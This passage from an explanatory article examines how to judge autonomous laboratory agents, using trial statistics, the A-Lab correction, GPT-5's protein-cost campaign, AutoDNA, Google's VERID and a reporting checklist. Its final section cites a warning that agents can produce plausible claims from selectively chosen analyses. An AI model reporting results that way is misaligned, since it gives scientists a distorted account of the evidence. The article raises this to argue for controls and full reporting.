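| Carnegie Mellon: the system blocked 6 of 6 planted faults | At least 61% |
| QuEra: the program recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials | 98.3 to 99.7% |

The GPT-driven system's true success rate at weighing could be anywhere from about half to nearly 100 percent. Carnegie Mellon's result is consistent with a system that misses up to 39 percent of faults. To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 5 percent, a system would need 59 successes in a row, and to show that it is below 1 percent, it would need 299.

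These calculations assume the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. The Carnegie Mellon team instead chose its six faults, one of each kind. A fixed rule that catches a missing plate once will probably catch it every time, so repeating the same six faults would add little. Most of the uncertainty is about untested faults, and no formula can estimate how often those will occur.

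QuEra's interval is narrow because it is based on 700 trials, but it applies only to the seven classes of disturbance that the company created, not to faults such as a failing pump or a damaged mirror. The success rate could also be lower in one class than overall. If all five misses had occurred in a single class of 100 trials, the success rate for that class would be 95 percent, with an interval from about 89 to 98 percent.

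Repeated attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. AFMBench tests each model three times on each of 100 tasks, for 300 runs in total. If the three attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4o's 65 percent score is about 59 to 70 percent. If GPT-4o's result on a task was nearly the same each time, the 300 runs provide only about as much information as 100, and the interval is about 55 to 74 percent.

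An average score also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. A score of 65 percent could mean that the agent always completes 65 percent of the tasks and never completes the rest. It could also mean that the agent has a 65 percent chance of completing each task on any attempt, so it would complete a given task three times in a row only 27 percent of the time. The first agent is much more useful, because a laboratory can learn which tasks to give it. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of agents in service tasks, where systems were much less likely to complete a task on every attempt than on a single one.

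A laboratory with time for 60 trials of a pipetting agent should therefore spread them across liquids and days rather than run them all on water in one afternoon. It could test three liquids on four days, with five trials of each liquid per day, and report the results by liquid as well as in total. Even if all 20 trials of a liquid succeeded, the true failure rate for that liquid could be as high as 14 percent.

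## Judging a complete autonomous experiment

The claim that an agent "did an experiment" covers much more than pipetting, which a laboratory can check by counting how often the agent transfers the right volume. For the claim to hold, the steps must have happened, the measurement must be valid, the conclusion must follow from the measurement, and the report must account for the help people gave.

A command log can't prove that the steps happened, and even when they did happen, evaporation at the edges of a plate can distort a measurement. Agents can also draw conclusions that their data don't support. R&D World's *NVIDIA Announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit with traction from nearly 50 partners* describes an April 2026 preprint on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents carried out their workflows competently, but in 68 percent of cases they ignored evidence they had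 already gathered.

Human help is the easiest part of an autonomous experiment to leave out of a report. For example, one account of Tetsuwan's centrifuge repair didn't mention the person who carried the plate.

Independently repeating an experiment by hand is a good test of its steps, measurement and conclusion together. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, manual experiments confirmed the conclusions of Adam, the robot scientist that studied yeast genes. R&D World reports that human chemists reproduced the gains from a 2026 campaign in which GPT-5.4 and an automated laboratory ran more than 10,000 reactions. But a repeat can't show how much help the original run needed, so someone has to record that during the run.

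### A-Lab and its 41 compounds

The best-known dispute over an autonomous experiment was about its conclusions. In November 2023, the developers of A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds. Robots mixed and heated powders, an instrument took an X-ray diffraction pattern of each product, and software compared that pattern with the one predicted for the target.

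In X-ray diffraction, the regular layers of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles. This produces peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged.

Critics questioned whether the products had been correctly identified from their X-ray patterns and whether the compounds were new. The chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues set out these objections in detail in 2024. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own set of positions in the crystal, but in real materials similar elements often share positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have the same basic framework, so the strongest peaks in their patterns fall in nearly the same places. Order adds extra peaks, but these can be too weak to see if the elements scatter X-rays almost equally. The critics argued that many of the products were probably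 known disordered compounds, and that the automated analysis wasn't reliable enough to show otherwise.

In *Author Correction*, A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded to both points. They acknowledged that readers could misinterpret the claim of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and changed the article to make this clear. They also withdrew one compound from the discussion because the training data had mistakenly included it, which left 40 reported successes. They then reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40, while the other four were inconclusive.

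The corrected count is therefore 36. If the withdrawn compound is also removed from the list of targets, the success rate falls from 71 percent (41 of 58) to 63 percent (36 of 57). That is still a substantial result for a robotic laboratory, but it no longer supports a claim that A-Lab discovered dozens of previously unknown materials.

Reviewers assessed the manual reanalysis after publication, which makes it stronger evidence than the software's original conclusion. It can show that the software interpreted a pattern correctly, but because it used the same kind of data, it can't tell apart two structures that give almost the same pattern. That requires another method, such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that scatter X-rays almost equally.

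A-Lab still needs people to fix it. Scientific American reported in 2026 that the lab halts when racks jam, samples spill or starting materials run out. The robots can't always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the lab's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

The article reports that A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but it does not say how many of these alerts there were. Without the number of repairs, readers cannot work out how much labour that speed saves. One person could look after several such laboratories if each needed one repair a week, but three repairs a night would amount to a night shift for the student.

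### Three campaigns from 2026

Language-model agents had a larger role in three more recent campaigns. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks searched for a cheaper way to make a protein.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory for experiments on DNA. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first presented the work in a preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*. *Nature* published the final paper on 4 November 2026, with "engineering" in the title changed to "operations", which fits the demonstrations better.

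Google's agents design molecules and test them on laboratory robots. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announced the work in October 2026. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, the software that connects the agents to the bench.

| | OpenAI and Ginkgo | AutoDNA | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make a fluorescent protein at a lower cost per gram | Store a sentence in DNA and read it back; find a cancer-linked mutation | Design molecules that bind to a chosen protein |
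| Agent's part | Choose recipes, interpret results, suggest ingredients | Search the literature, choose reagents, plan steps, write device code, analyse results | Design molecules, arrange experiments, read results, revise the designs |
| Machines | Instruments on linked carts, each with a robotic arm | More than 20 instruments | A liquid-handling robot and other bench instruments |
| Human part | Set the goal, write the robot protocols, prepare and load materials, improve ingredients, run the final tube tests | Supply reagents and consumables, maintain the machines | Review sequences and plans, supervise the robot |
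| Result | $422 per gram, against an earlier $698 | The sentence came back without errors; the system found the mutation | Strong binders for cancer targets |
| Controls | Protein standards, positive and negative controls, four copies of each recipe | The original sentence; an earlier clinical test | Controls that exposed a false hit in a test with myoglobin |

### GPT-5's recipes and Ginkgo's staff

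Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria, keep the liquid that contains the protein-making machinery (the lysate), and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts for 20 µL reactions in 384-well plates. It submitted each plate's design as a structured file, and software checked the volumes, the number of copies and the available stock. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check.

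Over six rounds, the cost of the protein fell below the benchmark that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford had published. Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was primarily limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That may fairly describe the work during a run, but people did much more over the whole campaign.

Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol. GPT-5 wrote notebook entries criticising the variation between copies of the same recipe, which exceeded 40 percent in early plates. In response, the staff diluted some stocks and changed others to prevent solids from forming, and the median variation then fell to 17 percent. The list of contributions names eight people who handled materials or did manual experiments, six who monitored the laboratory remotely and five who gave software support during the runs, but it doesn't give their hours.

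The largest improvement came in the fourth round, called Step 3. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) points out that GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer and the preprint describing the benchmark it was trying to beat in the same round that the staff introduced a better DNA template and a better lysate. The effects of these changes can't be separated using the published results. The team could have separated them by repeating the best earlier recipes with the new DNA and lysate.

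Before GPT-5 had access to the preprint, it had already suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in the benchmark recipe, including ribose and potassium phosphate.

A litre of the benchmark mixture costs $1,676 and yields about 2.4 g of protein, so the protein costs $698 per gram. The new recipe yields 3.04 g per litre at $422 per gram, so a litre costs about $1,283, or $393 less. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90 percent of the benchmark's cost, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used less of both, with 25 percent lysate by volume and 5 nanomolar DNA, compared with 30 percent and 8.7 nanomolar in the benchmark.

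The cost of the other ingredients fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. If the lower figure applies to the same recipe, their cost per litre fell from about $144 to $79. That accounts for $65 of the $393 saved per litre, and lysate and DNA account for the other $328. People set the amounts of lysate and DNA in the standard protocol, so most of the saving per litre didn't come from GPT-5's choices. Its recipes still had to produce more protein from less of both, and the higher yield further lowered the cost per gram.

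The final comparison also depended on manual work, because staff measured the $422 recipe by hand in 2 mL tubes. In the robots' 384-well plates, where less oxygen probably reaches the liquid, the same recipe made only 0.29 g per litre, against an estimated 0.25 g for the benchmark. The benchmark's figures come from the earlier publication, so differences in lysate or handling could explain part of the gap. Repeating the old recipe alongside the new one, with the same materials, would have been a valuable control.

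Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates used in the six rounds. In one, GPT-5 changed a required buffer volume to make room for other ingredients, so the wells exceeded 20 µL. In the other, it converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, and the wells contained only glucose and ribose. The designs had already passed the software's check, so this count does not measure GPT-5's error rate without it.

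Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives another account of what was probably the first flaw. OpenAI's Joy Jiao recalls that GPT-5 set the amount of water to a negative number to fit in more reagents. According to the article, technicians noticed this and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. The paper, however, reports that both flaws were discovered after the run. If the technicians did notice beforehand, their decision to continue was an intervention and should be counted.

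The number of attempts is also unclear. The six rounds used 480 plates and 29,527 recipes, but the paper reports more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes for the whole project. The main text doesn't explain the difference, which could include follow-up tests, discarded plates or both.

All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the work, but Jewett, whose record they broke, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". The result may not carry over to every protein. In a test of one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, six reached a level visible on a standard gel.

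### AutoDNA's stored sentence

To store data in DNA, software translates the data into the four letters of the genetic code, one machine synthesises strands with that sequence, and another later reads them. According to Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu*, AutoDNA stored the sentence "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change." At eight bits per character and two bits per DNA letter, its 47 characters need at least 188 letters.

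The system's agents had to coordinate many different machines. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, explains that the developers used a common format to describe what each instrument could do and how it was operated, and that the system tracked which instruments were busy and how far each step had progressed. The storage run lasted about 200 hours and took 11,382 device operations, or nearly one a minute.

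Recovering the sentence without errors is good evidence that the whole chain worked, because anybody can compare the result with the original text. It is weaker evidence that each operation worked. DNA storage normally uses many copies of each strand and often includes error-correcting information, so a message can be recovered even if some operations fail.

In the other test, AutoDNA found KRAS G13D, a cancer-linked mutation, in a sample where clinical tests had already identified it. The known answer was useful for checking the result, but a system that reported this mutation in every sample would also have passed. A stricter test would include samples with and without the mutation and hide from the agent which were which.

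People still replenished the supplies and maintained the machines. 中村 concludes that AutoDNA can carry out particular experiments on prepared equipment, which is a narrower ability than doing research in general.

### How VERID tracks the bench

Google's VERID is a digital twin that keeps a record of the bench's state. It extends PyLabRobot's tracking of volumes and tips by storing the record on a server, so the record carries over between programs and covers different instruments.

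The record is a tree. The deck contains plates, a plate contains wells, and each well has an entry for the reagent, its volume and the height of the liquid. An invented extract might look like this:

```
deck
  plate-3      lid: on
    well A1    buffer, 20 µL
  tip-rack-1   41 tips left
```

An agent divides an experiment into "command blocks", programs that each carry out one stage. Every block has to pass a simulation before the robot moves. Suppose the first block takes 80 µL from a well containing 100 µL, and a block two hours later requests 50 µL from the same well. A program that started again from the declared 100 µL would accept the request, and the pipette would draw air. VERID has recorded that only 20 µL remains, so the simulation can reject the block. It can also reject a block that reaches for a well under a closed lid, because VERID records which objects obstruct others.

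张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, adds that the checks cover tip collisions, attempts to draw from empty wells and mismatched containers. The system also keeps video and a log of the robot's actions, which help researchers trace problems.

A persistent record can also preserve mistakes. If the first block's transfer failed silently, a record based only on commands would stay wrong at every later stage until someone measured the well.

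### An apparent hit for myoglobin

An autonomous experiment needs controls because even a perfect record of the bench work can't show whether a molecule recognises its target. Google's system was searching for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, and appeared to have found a better candidate. Controls then showed that it did not recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules, and the next round gave better results, according to 张.

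A binding test can give a strong signal for the wrong reason, because a molecule may stick to the plastic or to another ingredient. The simplest control is to repeat the test without the target. These invented readings show how it can reverse a ranking:

| Molecule | Signal with myoglobin | Signal without myoglobin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Apparent hit | 900 | 870 | 30 |

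An agent that saw only the readings with myoglobin would choose the second molecule and base its next designs on it. The control shows that almost all of that molecule's signal is unrelated to myoglobin. A further control with an unrelated protein would show whether a molecule binds myoglobin specifically or proteins in general.

The example is a strong argument for including controls from the first round, since a closed loop can otherwise spend several rounds improving the wrong property. What it shows about the agent is less clear, because 张 doesn't specify whether the system or a scientist proposed the controls. If a scientist did, the agent didn't make the most important decision in the experiment.

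Google Research also reports proteins that bind cancer targets with "single-digit nanomolar" strength, meaning that a few billionths of a mole per litre occupies half of the target. Google describes the whole system as a research prototype.

### Reliability over long runs

A long experiment can fail often even if each operation is reliable. If *n* independent operations each succeed with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For 300 operations, this probability is about 74 percent when each succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, but about 5 percent when each succeeds 99 percent of the time.

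AutoDNA's storage run had 11,382 operations. If each had a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding, the run would be expected to have about 11 failures, or one every 17 or 18 hours, and the chance of no failures would be roughly 1 in 90,000. Since the run succeeded, either its operations were much more reliable than that, or the system or its staff dealt with the failures, or some failures didn't affect the result. A count of retries and repairs would help distinguish these explanations.

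Detection and recovery can improve the odds considerably. Suppose that a monitor detects a share *d* of failures and the system repairs a share *r* of those it detects. The probability that an operation ends correctly becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *dr*).

A detected failure that the system can't repair stops the run, but an undetected one lets it continue. For 300 operations that each succeed 99 percent of the time, the results are:

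| Detection and recovery | Runs that finish | Runs that finish without a fault | Share of finished runs with a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| Detects 90%, repairs none | 7% | 5% | 26% |
| Detects 90%, repairs 90% of those | 76% | 57% | 26% |
| Detects 99%, repairs 90% of those | 74% | 72% | 3% |

With 90 percent detection, adding repairs increases the share of runs that finish from 7 to 76 percent. But about a quarter of the finished runs contain a hidden fault, because the system can't repair faults it doesn't detect. Only better detection reduces that share. A laboratory that judged its system by how many runs finished might therefore invest in repairs when it needed better sensors.

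The calculation assumes that repairs fully restore the sample and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. It also treats failures as independent, although a bad batch of tips can cause many at once. Some experiments tolerate faults much better than others. Ginkgo's plates had four copies of each recipe, so one bad well left three good ones. But in an experiment that runs as a single chain of steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

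If people make the repairs, the improvement comes partly from their labour. In the example, a run that reached the end would have about three failures, so a laboratory that called someone for each detected failure would need nearly three interventions per run.

### What to report

Published results tend to include the successful run and leave out the other attempts. Agents could make this worse because they can analyse the same data in many ways with little effort. Fa and Culjak (2026) warn in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents can rapidly produce plausible claims supported by selectively chosen analyses. If an agent runs 20 independent analyses on data with no real effect, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, it has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one false positive.

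Controls should check for problems that can go unnoticed even when a run finishes. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among these problems.

A comparison with the laboratory's existing method should report both elapsed time and staff hours per valid result. Suppose the existing method takes 40 staff hours to produce 100 valid results, or 0.4 hours each. An agent finishes in half the elapsed time, but loading, repairs and checking take 30 staff hours and only 60 results are valid, so each one takes 0.5 hours. The agent is faster but uses more labour per valid result, which may be worthwhile if the laboratory needs an answer quickly.

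| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| All attempts | Every run that started, every design that a check rejected, and every analysis that the agent tried |
| Exclusions | Each discarded well, plate or run, the reason, who or what made the decision, and whether the result was already known |
| Interventions by type | The number of interventions and staff time for supplies, repairs, approvals, changes to the method, and scientific decisions such as adding a control |
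| Materials used | Samples, reagents, tips and plates for the whole campaign, including failed runs |
| Controls | Known positives and negatives, repeated reference samples, checks of sample identity, and an independent measurement of the main result |
| Comparison with the present human workflow | Staff hours, elapsed time, cost and errors for the same task, with the same materials and the same standard for a valid result |
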